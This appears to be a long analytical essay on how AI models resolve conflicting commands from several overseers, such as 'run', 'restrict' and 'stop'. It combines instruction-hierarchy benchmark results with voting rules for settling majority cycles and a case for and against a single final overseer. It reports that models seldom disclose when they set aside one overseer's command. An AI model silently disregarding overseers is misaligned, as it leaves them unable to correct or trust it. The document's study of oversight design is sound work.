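Text returned by a tool, such as a program's output, has no authority unless a higher-level instruction grants it some. Because the levels are ranked in a single order and the higher level always prevails, three instructions at three different levels can't form a cycle.

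When two instructions at the same level conflict, the one in the later message replaces the earlier one under the latest-wins rule. Root principles all come from the document itself, so none is later than another. If two of them conflict, the model should default to inaction.

In the example, the developer would be OpenAI, with the root and system levels, and the operator would come just below. The regulator has no level of its own. It could press OpenAI to change the rules, but if it typed "stop" into the product, its command would count as a user's, and the operator's "restrict" would override it. If all three overseers typed their commands into one shared chat, they would all be users, and the model should follow whoever wrote last.

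The document defines a superseded instruction as one that a later message contradicts, but elsewhere it refers to a later instruction, so it is unclear what a model should do with two conflicting lines in the same message. The model must also judge whether a new message continues the earlier request or changes the subject, using cues such as the time between messages. When a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model, the software keeps mainly the newest and most relevant parts, so an old command can disappear even if no one contradicted it.

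These rules date from 27 October 2025. OpenAI has since revised them, and *OpenAI Policies & Instructions*, a guide from the University of California, San Francisco, links to a version dated 18 December 2025. OpenAI also acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the document, so the rules are a poor predictor of what a model does.

### Position and message boundaries

An instruction's source usually determines its position in the conversation, the role the chat format gives its message, and the label that names its author. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tries to separate these three factors with WhoWins, a benchmark that keeps the wording of each instruction fixed and varies how it is presented to the model.

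WhoWins has 1,080 scenarios, each a small task with up to five conflicting instructions. In one, the model has to store some temporary files, and the instructions name five folders, from /scratch/a to /scratch/e. The names are arbitrary, so the model's only reason to prefer a folder is that someone asked for it. The instructions come from the operator, a configuration file, the user, a tool result, and a note that the model supposedly saved in an earlier session. The first two are both in the opening message, where operators normally put their policies.

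Laddha and colleagues tested 14 models that anyone can download: five from the Qwen 3 family, seven from the newer Qwen 3.5 family, and OpenAI's two gpt-oss models. The Qwen models ran both with and without "thinking", which is written reasoning before the answer, while gpt-oss always reasons. The 26 resulting configurations produced 1,887,356 scored replies. A program scored them without using a language model. A reply counts as decided if it followed an instruction that exactly one source had given, and the percentages below are shares of decided replies unless stated otherwise.

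In one experiment, the user's instruction and the saved note appeared either together in the message that set the task or in two separate messages before it. Depending on the configuration, models followed whichever came first 72% to 95% of the time when both were in one message, and 23% to 63% of the time when they were in separate messages. With the largest Qwen 3 model and no thinking, for example, the share fell from 85% to 26%, so separating the two usually reversed the result.

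| | Qwen 3 | Qwen 3.5 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First line wins, same message | 72–90% | 80–95% | 75–76% |
| First line wins, separate messages | 25–48% | 23–63% | 53% |
| Later line wins, among user, tool and note | 69–89% | 60–81% | 51–58% |
| Operator's line wins when it comes first | 6–17% | 12–42% | 63–76% |

When conflicting instructions arrive in separate messages, the Qwen 3 models come fairly close to always following the latest one, but within a single message they come closer to following the first, so no simple rule fits these figures. An operator that pastes its overseers' commands into one message will therefore often get a different result from one that sends them separately, even in the same order.

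The gpt-oss models also depart from OpenAI's rule for instructions at the same level. The user's line and the saved note both arrive as user messages, so the models should follow the later one, but they followed the earlier one 53% of the time. Laddha and colleagues found that the models followed the user's line and the note about equally often, so the models don't seem to treat the note as older just because its label mentions an earlier session. If they did, they would nearly always follow the user's line, whatever the order. OpenAI wrote its rules for the models in its own products, so this result doesn't show how ChatGPT behaves.

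### How often the operator wins

gpt-oss follows the operator's line over conflicting ones far more often than either Qwen family does. Laddha and colleagues point out that OpenAI trained gpt-oss to rank the operator above the user, though the families also differ in other ways, including their chat formats. Qwen 3 follows the operator's line, which is in the opening message, even less often than an ordinary line in the same early position.

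The gpt-oss figures are lower when they include every usable reply. These models often take no action, mainly because they ask for missing content, and such replies count as undecided. The larger gpt-oss model follows the operator's line in 51% of usable replies and the smaller one in 35%, compared with about 30% for the largest Qwen 3.5 model.

Position also affects the operator's win rate. On Qwen 3, moving the operator's policy from first to last raised that rate by 20 to 48 percentage points, but even then the policy won a majority in only three of ten configurations. On gpt-oss, the same move raised the rate by 12 to 20 points, to about 88%. Training a model to rank one overseer above another therefore did not remove order dependence.

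In tasks where the model had to call a tool or write a file, it followed a policy that came first less often when the policy was in the opening message, under the operator's own role, than when it was labelled text in an ordinary user message. The gap was 6 to 49 points and appeared in all 26 configurations. The role itself may not be the cause, because all three chat formats put the tool descriptions beside the operator's policy. In formatting tasks, which had no such tools, the drop did not appear in any configuration.

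Most of these instructions are a single line, so they are easier to spot than a rule in a real company's prompt. When Laddha and colleagues put 50 of the scenarios into realistic text, including an operator's prompt of about 200 words, the operator's win rate on gpt-oss fell by a further 15 to 30 points. On Qwen, the rate rose in some configurations and fell in others.

An overseer whose command lost would usually see only that the AI had done something else, not that there had been a conflict. At most 2.92% of decided replies to two-way conflicts mentioned the conflict or hedged about it, though Laddha and colleagues searched for fixed keywords and may have missed some indirect wording. In one exception, a Qwen 3.5 model listed all five instructions and said it would follow "the most immediate and explicit instruction", which it took to be the user's.

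### Whether the models count votes

Laddha and colleagues also tested what happens when several sources ask for the same thing. They split three to five sources into two camps, and the larger camp prevailed in 66% to 75% of decided replies. This might suggest a weak form of majority rule.

But a model could reach about the same figure without counting at all, by picking one source at random and following it. The experiment has 30 groupings of two against one, 20 of three against one, 10 of three against two and 5 of four against one. A random pick would favour the larger camp in

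$$\frac{30 \times \tfrac{2}{3} + 20 \times \tfrac{3}{4} + 10 \times \tfrac{3}{5} + 5 \times \tfrac{4}{5}}{65} \approx 69\%$$

of cases. A model that followed the majority would score 100%.

A more careful comparison gives a similar result. Laddha and colleagues estimated each source's strength from two-way conflicts and added up the chances of the sources in the larger camp, which predicts that the larger camp will win 68% to 69% of the time. It did better than this in 13 of the 26 configurations, but never by more than 7 points, and it did worse in two. Agreement therefore helps a little in some models, but the models mostly behaved as if they chose one instruction and ignored how many others supported it.

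This makes a majority cycle an unlikely explanation for what these models do, since a cycle comes from counting majorities. But a model that followed a randomly chosen command would sometimes go against the majority even when counting votes would work. If two overseers ordered "run" and one ordered "stop", it would stop a third of the time.

### Two-way tests and three-way conflicts

A designer might test an AI on every pair of instructions and assume that the results show what it will do with all three. Laddha and colleagues give an example in which this fails. With run, restrict and stop in place of their letters, suppose that a model draws one of several rankings at random for each reply and follows the highest-ranked instruction it has received. Two models draw their rankings with these chances:

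| Ranking, best first | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| run, restrict, stop | 50% | 20% |
| restrict, run, stop | 20% | 50% |
| stop, restrict, run | 30% | never |
| stop, run, restrict | never | 30% |

The two models have the same choice probabilities in two-way tests. The first model prefers run to restrict only when it draws its first ranking, which happens 50% of the time. The second does so when it draws its first or last ranking, which also happens 50% of the time (20% + 30%). Both models prefer each of the other two options to stop 70% of the time, because they draw a ranking with stop at the top 30% of the time.

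The two models follow each instruction at the same rates when only two are present, but they differ when all three are. The first then follows "run" 50% of the time, "stop" 30% and "restrict" 20%. The second follows "restrict" 50% of the time, "stop" 30% and "run" 20%. The first model also follows "stop" more often than "restrict" when all three are present, even though it follows "restrict" 70% of the time when only those two are.

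The two-way tests lose the same kind of information as a majority vote on separate pairs, but there is no cycle here. Run and restrict tie, both beat stop, and every ranking that either model can draw is transitive. A result with three overseers that contradicts what a designer expected from tests with two is therefore not evidence of a majority cycle.

How well conflicts between two instructions predict larger ones depends on the model. Laddha and colleagues used two-way results to forecast conflicts among three and five instructions. They scored each forecast from 0%, for a uniform guess, to 100%, for a forecast based on the actual rate at which each source won in each order. A forecast that also used the task's position in the conversation scored 60% to 76% on Qwen 3 but only 6% to 32% on gpt-oss. Even the forecast at 100% predicted the winner correctly in no more than 44% to 70% of replies,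 because the winner also varied with the scenario and from one attempt to the next.

### Obeying a stated ranking

In the results so far, the model had to work out who outranks whom. Laddha and colleagues also gave each instruction a priority from 1 to 6 and told the models that the lower number wins. The smallest models without thinking did little better than chance, at 51%. Qwen3.5-27B with thinking followed the rule in 98.5% of decided replies and in 87% of all usable replies. Thinking helped for most model sizes, but no model kept even two ranks in the right order in 95% of its usable replies.

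Yang and colleagues also tested larger commercial models. Their benchmark, Muses-Bench, tests 26 models on three kinds of tasks for several users: choosing among requests, guarding confidential information, and arranging a meeting. The conflict between the chief executive and the engineer is an example of the first. Each user has an authority level from 1 to 10, and a request from a higher level overrides a conflicting one from a lower level. The correct choice must also fit an overall goal, such as the company's security.

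The model first lists the requests it accepts and refuses. Yang and colleagues score the list with

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{correctly accepted}}{\text{accepted} + \text{should have accepted}},$$

which penalises both accepting a wrong request and refusing a right one. If three requests are valid and the model accepts two of them plus an invalid one, it scores 4/6, or 67%. A separate measure, execution accuracy, checks whether the model carries out the accepted requests and meets all their conditions, such as a word limit.

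| Model | Choosing requests ($F_1$) | Execution when users agree | Execution when users conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 94.2 | 86.8 |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 94.2 | 91.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.1 | 86 | 62 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 69.5 | 92.4 | 82.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 59.1 | 64 | 50 |

Conflicting instructions lowered execution accuracy for nearly every model. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate rose from 5.8% to 13.2%, even though it almost always chose the right request, so a model can identify whose request prevails and still carry it out badly. Newer versions were not always better at choosing. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 94.5, but GPT-5.2 scored only 57.1 and GPT-5.4 scored 74.4, before GPT-5.6 Sol reached 96.9.

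The benchmark uses the stated authority levels to determine the correct answer in each case. It could not score a case in which three overseers had equal authority and there was no overriding goal. The tests therefore cover only obedience to stated authority, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. All the requests arrive in one message, and WhoWins found that the first line has an advantage in that setting. Some of the errors could therefore come from the order in which the benchmark lists the users, at least for models that behave like Qwen and gpt-oss.

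Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) raised the number of ranks to as many as twelve in *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*. Their benchmark has 853 tasks, about half of them Python programming problems. Each problem comes with twelve ranked instructions about style, several of which conflict. One might require indents of two spaces, another four spaces and a third tabs. The model must write a working program that obeys the highest-ranked instruction in each conflict. The other tasks add similar conflicts to the instructions of 46 real AI agents.

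| Model | Passed, lower number wins | Passed, higher number wins |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42.7% | 46.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.4% | 34.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 34.1% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.2% | 28.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| Grok 4.20 | 31.7% | 30.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.3% | 26.6% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 14.7% | 22.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6.6% | 6.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4.1% | 3.4% |

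The scoring makes these results look worse than they are. A model fails a whole task if it breaks a single winning instruction, and a programming task has six of them on average. If a model obeyed each one 90% of the time, independently of the others, it would pass only 0.9⁶ = 53% of the tasks even if every program worked. The scores are also from spring 2026. GPT-5.4 did much worse than the later GPT-5.6 Sol at choosing requests in Muses-Bench, so its result here may be weak evidence about newer models.

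Zhang and colleagues built easier and harder versions of the programming tasks with the same number of winning instructions. The instructions had six ranks and no conflicts in the easiest version, and twelve ranks and up to eleven conflicts in the hardest. Accuracy was 7 points lower on the hardest version than on the easiest for Qwen3.5-9B, and 24 points lower for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Laddha and colleagues found no consistent drop in performance as conflicts were added, but they counted a reply as successful if it followed any of the conflicting instructions, even the wrong one.

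More reasoning greatly helped one model, GPT-5.4, which passed 15.5% of the programming tasks with no reasoning and 60.9% at the high setting. But the models also reacted to details that should not matter. When Zhang and colleagues changed the rank numbers by up to three without altering their order, five of the six models they tried flipped between pass and fail on 8% to 17% of tasks. Some of those flips may be ordinary variation between attempts. If not, an operator could change an AI's behaviour just by renumbering its overseers.

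The benchmark's prompt also includes a rule that the later of two conflicting instructions wins if they have equal rank. The tasks never test this rule, because their conflicting instructions always have different ranks. WhoWins found the opposite tendency when no ranking is stated, with the first line in a message usually winning. It therefore remains unknown how well a model follows the later of two equally ranked overseers when its prompt requires it to.

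### Order effects and majority cycles

WhoWins, Muses-Bench and the many-tier benchmark don't test for majority cycles. Their sources give single commands or requests, never a full ranking of the options, so a model can't work out which of two options a majority prefers. The benchmarks also don't test a model that sets the agenda for its overseers.

These tests also do not follow a model over many turns to see whether it keeps switching among the same options. Two parts of Muses-Bench run over several turns, but neither measures this switching. In the confidentiality scenario, Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth. This is a gradual decline rather than oscillation, but it is a reason not to rely on tests of a single reply. In the meeting scenario, the model must find a time that all required participants can accept. The best model succeeded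 80% of the time, and larger groups made the task harder. The usual difficulty was collecting everyone's constraints.

The WhoWins results show that the order of instructions can affect a model's choice even when there are only two, too few for a majority cycle. To test whether cycles also have an effect, an experimenter could give a model the three rankings from the example in all six orders. A second set of trials would change only the regulator's ranking, to stop over restrict over run, which makes restrict the Condorcet winner. If the model's choice varied equally with the order in both sets, order alone would be enough to explain the variation. If it varied more in the first set, the cycle would be a plausible cause of the difference.

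A test for oscillation would also have to allow for chance. Suppose the developer and the regulator take turns ordering "run" and "stop", and on each turn the model has a fixed probability *p* of following the newest command. If its choices are independent, it changes state whenever it follows the newest command twice in a row or ignores it twice in a row, which has probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2.$$

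With *p* at 0.89, the highest rate for Qwen 3 in the two-way tests, the model would change state on 80% of turns. With *p* at 0.5, it would still change state on half of them, even though it has no preference for the newest command. Real conversations probably differ from this calculation, because a model can read its earlier replies and may try to stay consistent with them. An experimenter who saw a model switching back and forth would therefore need to repeat the trial without new commands to find out how much of the switching the overseers had caused.

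## Ways to settle a cycle, including one final overseer

When the three overseers in the example vote on each pair of options, every majority is two to one, so the vote counts give no reason to set aside one result rather than another. In a larger group, the majorities can differ in size, which could provide a reason. Suppose a board of 11 controls the AI, and its members hold the same three rankings in unequal numbers.

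| Members | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | run | restrict | stop |
| 4 | restrict | stop | run |
| 2 | stop | run | restrict |

Run beats restrict by 7 to 4, restrict beats stop by 9 to 2, and stop beats run by 6 to 5. This is still a majority cycle, but its majorities now differ in size. Requiring more than two thirds of the votes for a win would end the cycle but leave both run and restrict unbeaten, so the board would still need a way to choose between them.

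### Ranked pairs

Ranked pairs, a rule Nicolaus Tideman proposed in 1987, takes the majorities from largest to smallest and accepts each one unless it contradicts those already accepted. Here it accepts restrict over stop, then run over restrict. Together these put run above stop, so the rule discards the 6–5 vote for stop over run, and the AI runs.

The argument for this is that the discarded majority was the weakest. If one of the six members who prefer stop to run had preferred run, there would have been no cycle, and run would have beaten both other options. Holliday and Pacuit's Split Cycle method also leaves run as the only undefeated option.

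But those six members still prefer stop after the decision. If one of them can propose switching from run to stop, the proposal passes and the cycle starts again. Ranked pairs, like any other way of choosing a winner, therefore settles a cycle only if the board treats the result as final until somebody has new information.

Members can also misreport their rankings. If the four who rank run last all claim to rank stop first, stop beats restrict 6 to 5 and still beats run. The AI then stops, which all four prefer to running.

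A less obvious defect is that two boards can each choose to run the AI but choose to restrict it when they vote together. Suppose a second board has 16 members. Six rank the options run, stop, restrict; five rank them stop, restrict, run; and five rank them restrict, run, stop. Ranked pairs discards the 10–6 vote for restrict over run and picks run, as it did for the first board. But if the two boards voted as one, restrict would beat each of the other options by 14 to 13.

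Young and Levenglick proved in 1978 that any rule that doesn't use chance and always picks a Condorcet winner has this defect. Brandl and Brandt (2026) add in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* that with three options, the conflict can arise only once groups reach nine voters. Two panels of four overseers could therefore merge without this problem with a suitable rule.

Ranked pairs doesn't help the original three overseers much, because their majorities are equal and a tie-break would determine the result.

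### The Borda count

The Borda count gives two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a last, so restrict gets 13 points, run gets 12 and stop gets 8. This puts the AI in restricted mode, even though a 7–4 majority prefers running it to restricting it. Restrict does well because only two members rank it last.

The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes the Borda winner as a compromise that no group strongly opposes. The usual criticism is that the Borda count favours bland options over distinctive ones. It can even reject an option that most people rank first when there is no cycle. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025), three people rank the colours blue, red, green, and two rank them red, green, blue. Red beats blue by 7 points to 6.

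Many developers already use something close to this rule. The standard way to train a language model on human comparisons is to learn a score for each answer. The survey shows that with unlimited data and a separate score for every answer, the scores rank the answers in the same order as the Borda count. A developer that trains on its overseers' comparisons this way has therefore chosen a way to break cycles, perhaps without noticing. Some developers first reduce the comparisons of each pair to a majority verdict, and the scores then rank answers by how many head-to-head votes they win. On the board of 11, each of the three options wins one head-to-head vote, so they all tie.

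The Borda count is also sensitive to near-copies of an option. Suppose somebody adds "run with a different log format", and every member ranks it just below ordinary run. With four options, a first place is worth three points. Run now gets 23 points and restrict gets 17, so the AI runs, even though no member has changed their mind about the original options and the new one came last. An AI that drew up the list could cause this by accident. According to the survey, near-copies are especially common among answers from language models, which often express the same content in many slightly different ways.

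A few insincere votes can have the same effect. Run wins if two or three of its five supporters move restrict to last place. If all five do, stop gets enough points to win, even though it is their real last choice. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that people who provide training feedback can also be tempted to misreport their preferences, because the training method combines them in this way.

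### Choosing by lottery

A board that can't agree on an option might agree to pick one at random, with a set chance for each. A maximal lottery is a set of chances that no single option or other lottery beats on average in the head-to-head votes. In a cycle of three options, each option's chance is proportional to the winning margin in the vote between the other two. The margins here are 7 votes for restrict over stop, 3 for run over restrict and 1 for stop over run. Run therefore gets a 7/11 chance, stop 3/11 and restrict 1/11.

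We can check this by comparing the lottery with restricted mode. When the lottery draws run, it beats restricted mode by 3 votes, and when it draws stop, it loses by 7. On average it gains 3 × 7/11 votes and loses 7 × 3/11, so the two tie. The lottery also ties on average with run and with stop.

Restrict has the smallest chance because its chance depends on the vote between run and stop, which was nearly tied. This seems odd, since restrict is the Borda winner.

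*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) compares nine voting rules for ranking AI systems, with tests in place of voters. Of these rules, only the maximal lottery has all three properties at the bottom of this table.

| | Ranked pairs | Borda count | Maximal lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board of 11 | run | restrict | run 7/11, restrict 1/11, stop 3/11 |
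| Three overseers | needs a tie-break | three-way tie | one third each |
| Always picks a Condorcet winner | yes | no | yes |
| Ignores near-copies | yes | no | yes |
| Groups that agree still agree after merging | no | yes | yes |

Brandl and Brandt prove that, under some technical conditions, including an unlimited supply of possible options, the maximal lottery is the only rule with both the merging property and a strong form of the near-copy property. The strong form requires that an option's chance of being chosen be divided among its versions according to a vote between only those versions.

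The lottery makes the result less predictable. It stops the AI 27% of the time, although nine of the 11 members would rather restrict it, and afterwards nobody can give a reason for the result except the draw. The lottery also leaves members with an incentive to lie. If one of the five members who rank run first falsely claims to prefer restrict, the margin for run over restrict falls from 3 to 1. This raises the chance of run, that member's first choice, from 64% to 78% and cuts the chance of stop from 27% to 11%.

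Drawing one member at random and obeying their first choice avoids such tricks, because a member's vote matters only if that member is drawn, and then it decides the result. On the board, this method chooses run with probability 5/11, restrict with probability 4/11 and stop with probability 2/11. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) notes that this method, called random dictatorship, has the merging property and the ordinary form of the near-copy property. But it can pass over an option that beats every other option head to head.

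### Drawing again

A lottery settles the cycle only if the board draws once. If the AI draws a new state every day, the chance that it changes state from one day to the next is

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{7}{11}\right)^2 - \left(\tfrac{1}{11}\right)^2 - \left(\tfrac{3}{11}\right)^2 = \tfrac{62}{121} \approx 51\%.$$

In the three-overseer example, if the AI picks each option with a probability of one third, there is a 67% chance that each new draw will differ from the last. The AI still oscillates, now because of random draws instead of votes.

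The board could keep the result of a single draw, but it would then have to decide who may ask for another. Suppose a majority vote is enough. Suppose also that every member values their middle choice half as much as their favourite, gives their last choice no value, and assumes the next draw will be final. Six members vote to draw again when the AI is running, and seven do when it is in restricted mode. When it is stopped, only five do, which is not a majority. The board therefore keeps drawing until it draws stop, which takes 3.7 draws on average, so the AI is certain to end up stopped even though a single draw has only a 27% chance of stopping it.

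Some groups might want the result to keep changing. *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making* (Brandl and Brandt, 2021) describes an urn full of balls, each labelled with an option. In each round, a random voter draws two balls, and the option they prefer wins the round. The voter relabels the losing ball with the winning option and puts both balls back. Occasionally, someone gives a random ball a random label, so that no option disappears for good. With enough balls and few random labels, the share of rounds that each option wins approaches its probability in the maximal lottery.

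This requires very little of the voters, who can come and go or change their minds. It suits a long series of small, separate choices much better than the state of one running system. A language model's answers to different people are closer to such a series. Maura-Rivero and colleagues show that training methods that look for a Nash equilibrium approximate the maximal lottery. If three answers form an evenly balanced cycle, such a method should give each of them a third of the time, and users would see the model switch only if they asked more than once. Standard training would probably lead the model to favour one answer through random variation.

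### Adding up strengths of preference

If every member rates the options from 0 to 1, the AI can add up the ratings and choose the option with the highest total. Like the weighted total that Yang and colleagues use, this rules out cycles but needs a common scale.

Suppose the five members who want the AI to run value restricting it half as much as running it, and the two who want it stopped value running it half as much as stopping it. The four who want it restricted value stopping it almost as highly, at 0.9. The AI could set every member's favourite to 1 and last choice to 0, or it could scale each member's ratings to add up to 1. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) assumes the second scaling in one of its models.

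| Scale | Run | Restrict | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite 1, last choice 0 | 6.00 | 6.50 | 5.60 |
| Each member's ratings add up to 1 | 4.00 | 3.77 | 3.23 |

The winner changes from restrict to run because on the lower scale the four members have to split their total between two options they like almost equally. Both scales treat members equally in some sense. The ratings don't show which scale is right, so the designer has to choose one, and that choice can decide the outcome.

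Ratings also reward exaggeration. On the upper scale, two of the five members who want the AI to run can get that result by lowering their rating of restrict from 0.5 to 0. Under the Borda count, moving restrict down could backfire by helping stop, but with ratings, lowering one option doesn't raise another. If every member exaggerated the difference between run and restrict as much as the scale allows, run would get 7 and restrict 4. These totals match a majority vote between the two, so the ratings would no longer show how strongly the members feel.

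A better scale can't remove the problem entirely. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, shows that one voter dictates the result of any rule that doesn't use chance, allows at least three outcomes and never rewards a false report. Fickinger and colleagues apply related results of Gibbard's to an AI that learns what several people want by watching what they do. If those people care mainly about what the AI will do later, any method without chance that nobody can manipulate either allows only two outcomes or lets one person choose. A method that uses chance can prevent manipulation only if it is a mix of methods of these two kinds.

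Preventing lying can therefore reduce total welfare. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that with *k* people, any training method that never rewards lying achieves at most 1/*k* of the best possible total welfare in the worst case. For example, suppose that on a board of 11, one option is worth 1 to the dictator and nothing to the other ten, while another is worth 0.99 to everybody. The dictator picks the first, for a total of 1 instead of 10.89. But allowing lying to pay off can be just as bad. The paper also shows that under one existing method, a single person who exaggerates can ruin the result for everyone else.

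Both results describe worst cases. The same study proposes a method that takes the median of what people seem to want on each feature of the AI's behaviour. With this method, people can gain little by lying if the AI can adjust each feature independently. The method might work for a set of unrelated limits, but it doesn't fit a choice between running and stopping.

A different approach is to make people give something up when they exaggerate. A later paper also called *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its users on Twitter in 2016. In less than a day, pranksters taught it to make racist comments by sending it a great many extreme messages, and they gave up almost nothing to do so.

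Fickinger and colleagues suggest that the AI learn instead from work people do for their own benefit, where a misleading demonstration hurts the person who gives it. If people care enough about those direct results, nobody gains by misleading the AI. Even when they care only as much about the demonstration as about the AI's later choice, the share of possible preferences that allow manipulation falls from a third to a ninth in a simple vote with three people and three options. For instance, an operator that claims to want restricted mode could have to use it for a month before the vote. Such a test is harder to design for a regulator that says "stop", because stopping would mostly hurt other people.

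### Overseers who expect different things

Overseers may disagree about what will happen as well as about what they want. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives an example in which a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30 and half a cake at 20. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

If the robot splits the cake, each gets 20. Suppose they agree instead that Alice gets all of a red cake and Bob gets all of a green one. Each then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this to splitting, even though neither cares about the colour. If the robot gave their interests fixed weights, at least one of them would expect less than 27, whatever the weights were.

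Critch and Russell prove a general version for agents that are efficient, in the sense that no other plan would look better to one overseer without looking worse to another. Such an agent judges each overseer's prospects by that overseer's own beliefs. It also changes their priority as evidence comes in:

$$\text{priority of overseer } i \;\propto\; w_i \times P_i(\text{observations so far}),$$

where $w_i$ is the overseer's starting weight and $P_i$ is the probability that the overseer gave in advance to what the agent has since observed.

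Suppose the developer expects a serious fault in 1% of months, the regulator expects one in 10%, and both start with equal weight. After six months without a fault, the developer's share of the priority is 64%. If a fault occurs in the seventh month, the regulator's share rises to 85%. The AI might then move from full to restricted operation, but this wouldn't be oscillation, because the AI would be responding to new evidence.

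This method avoids cycles for the same reason that any weighted total does, and it needs the same comparable measures of utility. It also gives overseers more influence for good forecasts, rather than for good aims. An overseer who gave no chance to something that then happened would permanently lose all influence. The overseers accept these terms in advance because each expects to be right, but one who loses influence may not want to honour them later. Critch and Russell assume that the overseers know one another's beliefs when they create the agent, and leave continued control over it to future work. Their analysis therefore doesn't cover an overseer with a stop button, such as a regulator who could still press it after their priority had shrunk.

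### Any overseer may stop, all must agree to restart

The AI could stop on any one overseer's vote and restart only when all of them agree. As with the three overseers earlier, this restart rule prevents the AI from oscillating between running and stopping.

Its main advantage is catching more faults. Suppose three overseers each independently notice a real fault 60% of the time and raise a false alarm on 1% of days without one.

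| Votes needed to stop | AI stops when there is a fault | AI stops on a day without one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.6% | 2.97% |
| 2 | 64.8% | 0.03% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 0.0001% |

If a missed fault would be a disaster and a needless stop does little harm, the top row is clearly the best. If people depend on the system every day, about one false stop a month may be too many, and 11 overseers would cause one about every ten days. Restarting also becomes harder as the group grows. If each overseer is available and satisfied on 90% of days, all three agree on 73% of days, but all 11 agree on only 31%.

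The rule is much worse when overseers disagree about aims rather than facts. On the board of 11, either of the two members who rank stopping first can halt the AI and then refuse to restart it. The other nine can only offer concessions, so an overseer who can stop the AI can also bargain for something else in exchange for restarting it.

A milder version would let any overseer stop the AI for a day, after which the AI would return to its earlier state unless a majority confirmed the stop. The board would confirm a stop 6 to 5 if the AI had been running, but reject it 9 to 2 if the AI had been in restricted mode. The outvoted overseer could then stop the AI again, so the rule would have to require new evidence for a second stop, and somebody would have to judge whether the evidence was new.

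### The case for one final overseer

Giving one overseer the last word would answer that question, break ties and decide when a vote is over. If this overseer has a transitive ranking, so does the AI. The order of the votes no longer matters, and the AI can follow the latest command without a count.

Fickinger, Critch and colleagues provide a further argument for a final overseer, although they don't recommend one. An AI that serves one person shares that person's goal, so the person has every reason to be honest with it. When an AI serves the combined interests of several people, each still pursues their own interests and may gain by misleading it. With a final overseer, the AI would no longer have to listen to people who exaggerate, though the overseer still would.

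Having one final overseer also makes correction more reliable, because that overseer can reverse any order without being blocked by a deadlock or a missing vote. The designer doesn't first have to settle Harms's open question of whether a team can be a principal.

Having one final overseer also makes responsibility clearer. When 11 members each hold part of the decision, each can blame the others for a bad result. Perez's survey of AI governance instruments found few binding requirements about stopping, which suggests that responsibility is often unsettled in practice. Benthall and Shekman argue that designers should identify an AI's principals and decide whose interests take priority before working on the technical details. Their argument supports a clear order of priority, but not necessarily one with a single person at the top.

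### The case against

The most serious objection to a single final overseer is that everyone else depends on that party's goodwill. In the worst case of Kleine Buening and colleagues' theorem, a dictator takes a small gain that causes the others a large loss. Formal authority over an AI also makes its holder a target, since an attacker who steals one set of credentials or threatens one person controls the whole system.

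Critch and Russell also argue that if two nations can't agree on how a jointly owned AI should behave, each may build its own, and both will have less time to make their systems safe. Critch says his main motive for the work is to prevent such races. On this view, a final overseer who makes one AI more orderly could make the world less orderly, because rivals excluded from control would rather build their own than submit. The argument applies best to powerful states and companies, which, unlike ordinary users, can afford to build their own systems.

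A single overseer also has nobody to catch their mistakes. Suppose a question has a right answer and each of three overseers finds it 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority of the three is right 89.6% of the time. If they all rely on the same faulty report, the majority is no better than one of them. If one overseer is right 95% of the time, adding two who are each right 80% of the time, with equal votes, lowers the result to 94.4%. Whether extra overseers help therefore depends on whether they know something different and are nearly as reliable as the first. This reasoning doesn't apply to a cycle that comes from conflicting interests, since there may be no right answer for a majority to find.

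### When the one overseer is a group

The final overseer of a commercial AI is usually a company or a state, which is a group. If the board of 11 ran such a company, its members would have the same cycle, and whoever set its agenda could choose the result. Benthall and Shekman note that company directors may have to balance different classes of shareholders and can change the weight they give each as circumstances change. A company may therefore have no fixed ranking for its AI to follow.

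Moving the cycle inside the company still helps, because a company has a chair and deadlines, which Dobra credits with keeping committees stable. But if the board keeps reversing itself, the AI receives "run", then "stop", then "restrict" from the same legitimate source, and can't tell whether the board is cycling or the company keeps learning new facts. An overseer that wants to be treated as one party should at least send a reason with each reversal, so that someone can later check which was happening.

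A designer can give one party the final command over an AI, but can't prevent someone else, such as a government, from having power over that party. In the June 2026 dispute over Claude Fable 5, Anthropic had technical control of the model but obeyed a government order that it disagreed with.

### A final word only when the others fail

The final overseer's role could be limited to cases without a Condorcet winner. If cycles are rare, that overseer would seldom decide anything, and the others would keep most of their influence. The rule is open to abuse, however, if the overseer who breaks cycles also votes. Suppose the overseers really hold these rankings:

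| Overseer | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Developer | run, restrict, stop |
| Operator | restrict, run, stop |
| Regulator | stop, restrict, run |

Restrict beats both other options by two votes to one. But if the developer settles cycles, it can claim to rank restrict last. Stop then beats restrict, while restrict still beats run and run still beats stop. This creates a cycle, which the developer settles in favour of run. Dobra's economics chairman decided when the department was tied, but had no vote of his own. The same rule would prevent this trick, because an overseer whose ranking isn't counted can't create a cycle by misreporting it.

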